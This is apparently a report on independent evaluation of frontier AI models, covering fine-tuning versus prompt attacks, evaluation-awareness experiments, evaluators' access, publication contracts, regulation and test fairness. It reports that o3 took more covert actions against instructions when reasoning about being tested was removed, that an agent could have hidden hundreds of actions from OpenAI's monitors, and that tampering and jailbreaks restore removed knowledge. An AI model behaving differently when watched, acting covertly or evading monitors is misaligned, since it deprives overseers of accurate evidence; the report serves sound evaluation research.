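|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting had the best overall balance between removing the dangerous knowledge and keeping the rest. An evaluator that could only send prompts would have raised the model's score by 2 points and concluded that the knowledge was probably gone. Tampering raised the score by 40 points. TAR resisted tampering best, but its model often had trouble writing fluently.

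Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. It needed no more than 128 examples, too few to teach a model much biology. The tampering attacks also took less computing power than the best prompt attacks, so deeper access could save evaluators time as well as reveal more.

This evidence is directly relevant when the threat model includes people who can modify the model because they have downloaded it, stolen it or bought a service that lets them fine-tune it. Che and colleagues argue that tampering is also useful for evaluating a model that customers can only send prompts to, because it gives a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. UK AISI then tried its own attack, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

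Tampering results also helped predict how badly prompts could make a model behave. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 with results from prompt attacks alone and 0.83 with tampering results added. The share of variation that the predictions explained (the square of the correlation) therefore rose from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain.

All 65 models came from the same small model, and 64 were snapshots from only eight training runs, so the pattern may not hold for a frontier system. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one method predicted success with the other.

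Fine-tuning tests can also overestimate risk, since a fine-tuned model may give dangerous help that no prompt would get from the original. Evaluators should therefore report fine-tuning results, which bear on model theft, separately from prompting results, which bear on ordinary misuse.

*TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tampering attacks and defences, which should make such tests easier to compare. It also measures how useful a model remains after an attack, because tampering, like a jailbreak, can make it less capable.

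### Changing what a frontier model notices

Both sets of experiments used downloadable models that were well behind the frontier. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives some evidence from leading closed models, most of it about evaluation awareness. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's chain of thought and measured how often the model then took covert actions that broke its instructions or worked against its users' aims. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning elsewhere.

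An evaluator that could only read o3's reasoning might have noticed that the model suspected a test, but could not have measured how much this suspicion affected the model's behaviour. Editing the reasoning requires more than ordinary black-box access but much less than full access to the model's internals.

Using activations from its own Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, in this model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Outside evaluators without access to activations could not have repeated either experiment.

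Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the results. This goes too far, as Claude Mythos 5's results in UK AISI's sabotage test suggest. Apollo also has an interest in the access it recommends, which would benefit its own work. But the o3 experiment shows that awareness can hide a substantial share of a model's misbehaviour, and it makes little sense to ask evaluators to measure this without the necessary tools.

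### Theft, leaks and delay

Developers have reasons to hesitate. Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with Google's support and input from 39 experts. They list seven security risks:

- someone steals a working copy of the model;
- someone learns enough about how the company built the model to make a similar one;
- someone with deep access secretly alters the model;
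- someone finds ways round its safeguards;
- someone exposes sensitive material by accident;
- an attacker steals an evaluator's login details;
- an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends.

The closest precedent for a leak through outside testing is Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers unrestricted access to the model's underlying files, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. After such a leak, a company cannot take the model back or control how people use it.

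The LLaMA leak is a good argument against sending evaluators copies of the weights, but evaluators can have deep access without a copy. Most of Hurel and colleagues' other examples don't involve outside evaluation. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents, so nobody outside the companies can say how large the risk is.

Shallow access also carries some risk, because someone can train another model using only a model's answers to prompts. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to train its own models on OpenAI's outputs. But giving a known evaluator this access a few weeks before a model goes on sale to millions of people adds little to that risk. Log-probabilities reveal more than answers alone, and researchers have used them to work out details of a model's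 size and architecture.

The evaluator's findings could be dangerous too. A successful jailbreak, or a set of training examples that restores a model's weapons knowledge, would help an attacker who obtained it. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and logs of who opened which files. These precautions are ordinary in other industries, and they would have to cover the evaluator's computers as well as the developer's.

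Staff time and delay are harder to avoid. Someone at the company has to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the access and following common standards so that the two sides have less to negotiate. Some of the work and delay would still remain.

A test of 20 business days can also delay a release, or the model may change so much during the test that the findings no longer apply. Developers could give evaluators an early version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 four weeks before release. Evaluators would then need a few more days to repeat their most important tests on the final version.

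### Which protections have been tried

The main proposals would let evaluators work with the inside of a model while the developer keeps control of it. Some are already in use, while others are still largely theoretical for models of this size:

| Protection | How it works | Use by outsiders on closed frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface, for prompts | The model stays on the developer's servers | Routine |
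| Access through an interface, for fine-tuning and internals | The evaluator sends training examples or asks for particular measurements, and the weights stay where they are | Partial |
| On-site work | Evaluators use the company's computers, under its security rules | Recent, with METR's and Apollo's embedded teams |
| Secure enclaves | Protected hardware runs the test without exposing the model or the questions | Not yet reliable at full scale |
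| Zero-knowledge proofs | The developer proves that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the model | Not yet reliable at full scale |

Companies have at various times offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how a model picks its next token. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given UK AISI and CAISI scores from their filters, details of how their safeguards work and lists of known weaknesses. But in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. The embedded teams that began work later that year have almost the same access as employees, but this doesn't necessarily include activations or gradients, since many employees don't need them.

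Secure computing would solve the hardest part of the problem by letting the developer keep its model hidden from the evaluator and the evaluator keep its questions hidden from the developer. But Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large calculations. Secure enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time. Apollo claims that white-box access is compatible with protecting a company's secrets, but it is more confident than its evidence justifies, because it leaves the technical details for researchers to work out.

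In the meantime, Apollo suggests a more limited arrangement in which a developer that can suppress a model's awareness of being tested gives outside evaluators the same control through an interface. Evaluators could then compare the model's behaviour with the control on and off without seeing its internals. They would have to trust that the control worked as the company described, though they could partly check this by seeing whether the model mentioned tests less often when it was on.

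Fine-tuning through an interface looks like the best form of deeper access to offer first. It produced the largest changes in both Che and colleagues' experiments and AISI's auditing game, and the weights can stay on the developer's servers. Some companies already sell fine-tuning to customers, so they have much of the equipment they need. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside testing, recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune any model that users can. The company would also need to leave evaluators' training examples unfiltered, because removing the dangerous ones would hide the abilities evaluators were looking for.

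## Who decides what evaluators may learn and publish?

A company can give an outside evaluator deep access to its model and still keep the findings from the public. The contract between them usually determines what the evaluator may publish, and the company has the stronger position in negotiating it because it can refuse access altogether.

### The terms of a contract

Suppose an evaluator learns from a company's records that training rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning. Whether the public hears about it depends on several terms:

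- A confidentiality clause forbids the evaluator to reveal non-public information, including those records.
- A right of review lets the company read the report before publication and comment on it.
- A right of approval lets the company stop the report from appearing.
- A right of redaction lets the company remove particular passages, such as the one about training.
- A right to disclose redactions lets the evaluator tell readers that the company removed something, and whether the conclusions depended on it.

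A company's right to approve publication can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. If three out of ten evaluations find a serious problem and companies block two of those three, readers see eight reports, and the share that found a serious problem falls from 30% to 12.5%.

Redaction does less damage when readers know about it. Suppose companies remove something important from one report in five. If evaluators cannot disclose which reports were redacted, readers have to allow for a 20% chance that any given report is missing something important. Disclosure would let readers limit that worry to the reports that mention redactions.

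When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal power to block some conclusions but did not use it. METR could in any case publish anything that relied only on public information. METR thinks it reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks, and it preferred to try out the practicalities before anyone formalised the relationship. This makes sense for a pilot, but an informal understanding offers little protection when a finding is bad enough for the company to insist on its legal rights.

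Terms vary even between engagements with the same evaluator. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The terms were stricter when METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators published that an agent could have hidden hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

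An evaluator can describe its redactions without revealing their contents. After METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been removed: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of these redactions affected the conclusions. METR's spring 2026 report on four companies included a similar statement.

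Evaluators may also hold back when no contract clause requires it. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction choices reflected a fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A better contract would not remove that fear as long as companies can choose whether to invite anyone.

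### Payment and work for rivals

METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, but companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company that withdrew this support could therefore disrupt METR's other work as well as an evaluation.

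Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic will pay it directly for its embedded work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. If Accenture reports an unwelcome finding, it could lose that business as well as its evaluation fee. Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, but few evaluators can raise as much as METR, which obtained commitments of about $71 million in six months.

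Companies also worry that an evaluator will carry their secrets to a competitor. Reuters reported that the companies discussed having staff watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would reduce the chance of a leak, but it would also make it harder to compare companies the way METR did in its spring report. Small evaluators would have to turn down work, which could leave them more dependent on a single company.

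An evaluator can address part of the problem by limiting what its own staff can see. At METR, only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers, and colleagues refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also tells its staff not to comment on companies based on non-public information. The drawback is that the people who know most about a company may be less free than their colleagues to discuss it.

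These precautions do not remove the risk entirely. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but companies have some reason to ask how well an evaluator protects what it learns.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

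In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access. Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for evaluators.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition that Accenture would struggle to meet. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

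Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property.

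The three fired OpenAI safety researchers published a letter urging the company not to use their dismissal as a pretext for abandoning outside evaluators. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said that when Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told an executive.

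OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company as saying that it did not fire the researchers for raising safety concerns and that it agrees with the letter about embedded evaluators and monitoring.

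Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed what the alleged breach was. Whatever the reason for these dismissals, a contract that allows interviews is less useful if employees do not know what they may safely say. Evaluators depend on employees to explain the records and to mention things nobody thought to ask about.

Contract negotiations were going on at the same time. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of them said that Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

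Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information rather than approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

What an evaluator can publish depends largely on what counts as confidential. If almost everything the evaluator sees inside the company is confidential, the company's right to withhold confidential information is close to a right to approve the report. Even if the company promises never to interfere with the evaluator's conclusions, it can still block publication of the evidence needed to support them.

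On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its new arrangements the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

CNA describes a system in which evaluators gain more access and more freedom to publish as they move up:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
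|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR's team of six received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto a report and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was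 justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are much better for readers than those of the GPT-5.6 Sol test. Their main weakness is that they exclude architecture, because a change in how a model is built can affect safety. For example, if a new design does most of its reasoning in internal numbers, people can no longer follow that reasoning by reading the model's chain of thought. But architecture is also among the most valuable things a competitor could learn, so secrecy and safety conflict here, and METR cannot resolve that conflict by being trustworthy.

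SecureBio has less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. A company may reasonably want to see how a new partner handles secrets, but this arrangement gives an evaluator a reason to please the company while the company can still block its report.

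Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' daily work better than their authority, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot make them leave.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before its team moved in. In these reports, a company argues, with evidence, that the danger from its models is low. METR received an unredacted copy of the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for a review published in March 2026. It also assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR later reused evidence from that review, including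 five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In a review published in May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support one of its claims. The report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few participants, that its questions were too coarse, and that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake that would change the result of a 20-person survey by five percentage points. METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic's argument considered only full automation, although AI could greatly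 speed up research, and add to the danger, long before it replaced the researchers.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. By then METR had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

The review shows that an evaluator with access to non-public material can publish a negative verdict on a company's reasoning. METR published both its original review and an updated one that reflected changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers could see what the criticism achieved. But Anthropic could accept the verdict fairly easily, because METR did not claim that the model was dangerous.

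In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. It also found that the public version of the August risk report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating.

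In a companion study of that acceleration, METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the change.

When a developer redacts important evidence, readers have to take much of the evaluator's assessment on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

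Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drove the speedup would be commercially harmful and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

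McCandlish's argument about other developers is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would spread quickly. But the same argument could be used to withhold almost any evidence about this risk, and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer secrecy because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. As a compromise, a second group of experts could read the full evidence in confidence and say whether they agree with METR. This would protect the secrets while giving readers a second opinion.

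### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in the same week that California sued the company over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" of its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models. Each has a separate agreement:

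| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The first phase covers only that run |
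| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

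A stricter rule applies to what staff say in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two days. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one person's mistake as fact, but it may also keep a true account from the public if there is no written record.

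The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also saw the announcement as a retreat. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that the company can in many cases approve the individual members of an evaluator's team.

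OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. It has preliminarily agreed to a wider test of its monitoring and, like Transluce, intends to hold a longer assessment in early 2027. The first phase is therefore a poor basis for judging the whole programme, but its terms give OpenAI more say over whom evaluators meet than Anthropic appears to have under its own terms.

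Goodfire's assignment is closer to technical help than to independent oversight. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not expect the same kind of report from it as from Apollo.

### Which rules bind whom

The rules that exist mostly leave these details to the contract:

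| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU | They must evaluate their models, though not necessarily through outsiders |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | They must use independent external evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
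| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody legally; its signatories made a voluntary pledge | They should work with independent auditors or evaluators |
| AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard | Those who adopt it | They should meet minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency |

The European code is the most specific about when a company needs outside evaluators. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for large-scale risks, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. It can skip outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip outside testing if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

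Both exceptions depend heavily on the company's own judgement. The company makes the initial comparison with the older model and decides whether a candidate is qualified. Because evaluators are already short of time and staff, a company might make a real effort and still fail to find a qualified one, so regulators would need to look at how hard it searched. Signing is also optional, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but can choose another way of doing so.

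California's 2025 law relies on public disclosure, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how much they involved third parties in assessing it. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so. In 2024 the state's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports.

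The White House accord is one page long and does not specify how evaluations should work, what evaluators may see or what they may publish. A company could therefore claim to honour it with a short test, a hand-picked evaluator and a secret report. Still, the accord may have encouraged Anthropic and OpenAI to act, as both cited it when they announced their embedded evaluators.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves, based on how much the auditor has to take for granted. They differ from the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, which describe what an evaluator receives.

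At AAL-1, an auditor spends a limited time on a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, but do not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet. At AAL-4, the auditor would check continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company.

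By these definitions, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1, since METR had limited access to one model and relied on OpenAI's answers. METR's November work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2. Such a label would help readers who cannot interpret a long description of access, but someone other than the company would have to assign it.

The proposal would also partly address the problem of redactions by giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators that would benefit from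 more auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. The paper's recommendations are not binding, so a regulator would need legal powers to demand the unredacted report.

### Researchers without a contract

A researcher who tests a public model as an ordinary customer has not signed a confidentiality agreement and can usually publish without asking anyone. But the customer terms may forbid attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and the company can close the researcher's account. In September 2024 OpenAI warned some users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden chain of thought, and threatened to cut off their access. The company may find it hard to tell research from an attack because both can involve the same prompts.

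The law only partly protects outside evaluators. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, but this policy does not prevent a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It is also unclear whether testing a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous medical advice counts as security research.

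In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. A legal safe harbour would rule out lawsuits over such research, while a technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting researchers register beforehand or appeal to an independent reviewer. Researchers need both, because even if they are safe from lawsuits, they cannot finish a study without an account. Registration would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers, which companies worry about, and a company could still act against anyone who caused real harm.

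The EU code includes a limited safe harbour. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to certain models after release, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data or endangering the public, and must follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would greatly increase the danger. Signatories can set criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the promise does not cover everyone who finds a problem.

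Bounty programmes let outsiders attack a system, often on condition that they keep their findings confidential. OpenAI's 2025 bounties for jailbreaks related to biological weapons required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak of this kind secret. But if an agreement also covers how many flaws were found and how serious they were, the company decides whether the public learns how its safeguards performed.

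Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that software security researchers have used for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it a fixed time to respond, often 90 days, and then publishes. In 2023 a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output passages of its training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later.

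The method works less well for AI models than for ordinary software. A company may be able to block one version of a jailbreak within days, but removing the underlying weakness could require retraining. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so the researcher has to warn all of them. A fix by one company could alert attackers to try the others. AI companies would benefit from a shared channel for such reports, with a common deadline. If people have already downloaded a model, even a quick fix protects only those who install the new version.

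## How can one judge whether a test was fair to both sides?

A developer and an evaluator can both call the same test unfair and mean different things by it. The developer may object that its rival faced an easier test, while the evaluator objects that the contract kept important findings secret. Fairness in testing has at least three meanings:

- Equal means: the people attacking a safeguard have knowledge, time and tools that match those of the people defending it.
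- Equal treatment: the evaluator tests different developers' models under the same conditions.
- Fair procedure: both sides know the rules, the developer can correct errors, and the evaluator is free to report what it found.

A test can be fair in one of these ways and unfair in another. Here are three invented tests of whether chatbots refuse to forge invoices:

| Invented test | Equal means | Equal treatment | Fair procedure |
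|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer gets the same 100 prompts a month ahead and can challenge the scoring, and the evaluator publishes everything | No, because the attackers cannot adapt | Yes | Yes |
| Red-teamers who know the defences spend four weeks on one company's chatbot and a day on its rival's, under the same open rules | Only for the first company | No | Yes |
| Red-teamers who know the defences spend four weeks on each chatbot, but each company can block the report | Yes | Yes | No |

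A test that is fair in all three ways can still give a wrong result. Suppose the evaluator fixes every problem in the table but uses a grader that counts any document headed "Invoice" as a forgery. Chatbots that help honest businesses with their billing would fail. An unfair test can also give a correct result. An evaluator might attack a chatbot without warning and refuse to hear the developer's side, but if the chatbot's forged invoice gets past an accounts department, the safeguard has still failed.

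### Why testers may need more access than attackers

Testers who get exactly the access that a real attacker would have are still at a disadvantage. After a release, thousands of people may attack a model for months, while an evaluator usually has a small team and a few weeks. If the evaluator can't have more time, deeper access may partly make up for the difference.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a flaw takes an average of 1,000 hours of searching to find, and each hour has the same chance of finding it. The probability of finding it within t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/1,000). Two testers working full-time for 20 business days, the minimum in the EU's code of practice, search for a total of 320 hours. Attackers search for a total of 2,000 hours after the release.

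| Who searches | Hours | Speed | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers with an attacker's access | 320 | Normal | 27% |
| Testers with deeper access | 320 | Five times faster | 80% |
| Attackers | 2,000 | Normal | 86% |

The worst outcome for the developer is that the testers miss the flaw and attackers then find it. If the two searches are independent, the chance of this is 63% when the testers have only an attacker's access, and 17% when deeper access makes them five times faster. To match the attackers' 86% chance of finding the flaw, the testers would need to be 6.25 times faster.

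The 2,000 hours are plausible, since participants in Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers contest spent more than 3,000. The assumption of a constant rate is more doubtful. Attackers learn from each other, which makes their later hours more productive, but they also waste time trying the same ideas. The fivefold speedup is the weakest assumption, because access helps much more with some flaws than with others. Log-probabilities can expose a rare answer in one run, but only if the tester knows which question to ask.

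People hired to break into computer systems also want more access. In interviews for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), they overwhelmingly recommended moving from black-box towards white-box tests, which save time and money and can cover more of the system. In some tests, the client assumes that an attacker will eventually get into one of its computers, so it gives the testers that access at the start. However, full reviews of source code are rare because they cost too much.

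AI testing offers some similar evidence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year in which both organizations could test the company's systems at several stages of development. CyberScoop reported that the testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic concluded that deeper access could help government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses, and UK AISI said its evaluations had benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. But nobody gave a similar team ordinary access for comparison, so the testers' skill may explain part of their success.

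Giving red-teamers extra access also makes a good result more convincing. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to have at least as much access and information as the novices they imitate. In their example, red-teamers can also combine the useful parts of any number of conversations into one answer, while a real novice would be more constrained. If evading the safeguards still takes the red team a lot of work, it should take a novice at least as much.

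A bad result is harder to interpret, because testers with deep access may find flaws that no real attacker could exploit. For example, a tester who can use a model's gradients might find a string of characters that gets past its refusals but that nobody would have found by typing prompts. The developer could then look careless because of an attack that will never happen, and might spend time defending against it instead of against real ones.

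Evaluators can deal with much of this problem by reporting results by access level. Suppose they find two flaws with an ordinary account, three more when they can see the filters' scores, and another five when they have the model's weights. They then try the eight later flaws from an ordinary account, and four work. They should report that customers could now exploit six of the ten flaws, and that the other four still require inside information or the weights.

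Testing the flaws again from an ordinary account is important because an attack may be much easier to use than to find. Finding the string of characters may have required gradients, but anyone who sees it online can paste it into a chatbot. The four remaining flaws also matter if someone might steal the model's weights, and they matter immediately if the developer plans to publish the weights.

### One set-up for every model, or the best for each?

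A test can be unfair even when every model takes it under the same conditions, because those conditions may suit one model better than another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the EU, separates how models produce answers from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. But how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn, because a prompt that doesn't work well on a model reveals little about what that model can do.

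One dispute over fairness concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's standard software gives every model the same minimal interface. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that this software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long.

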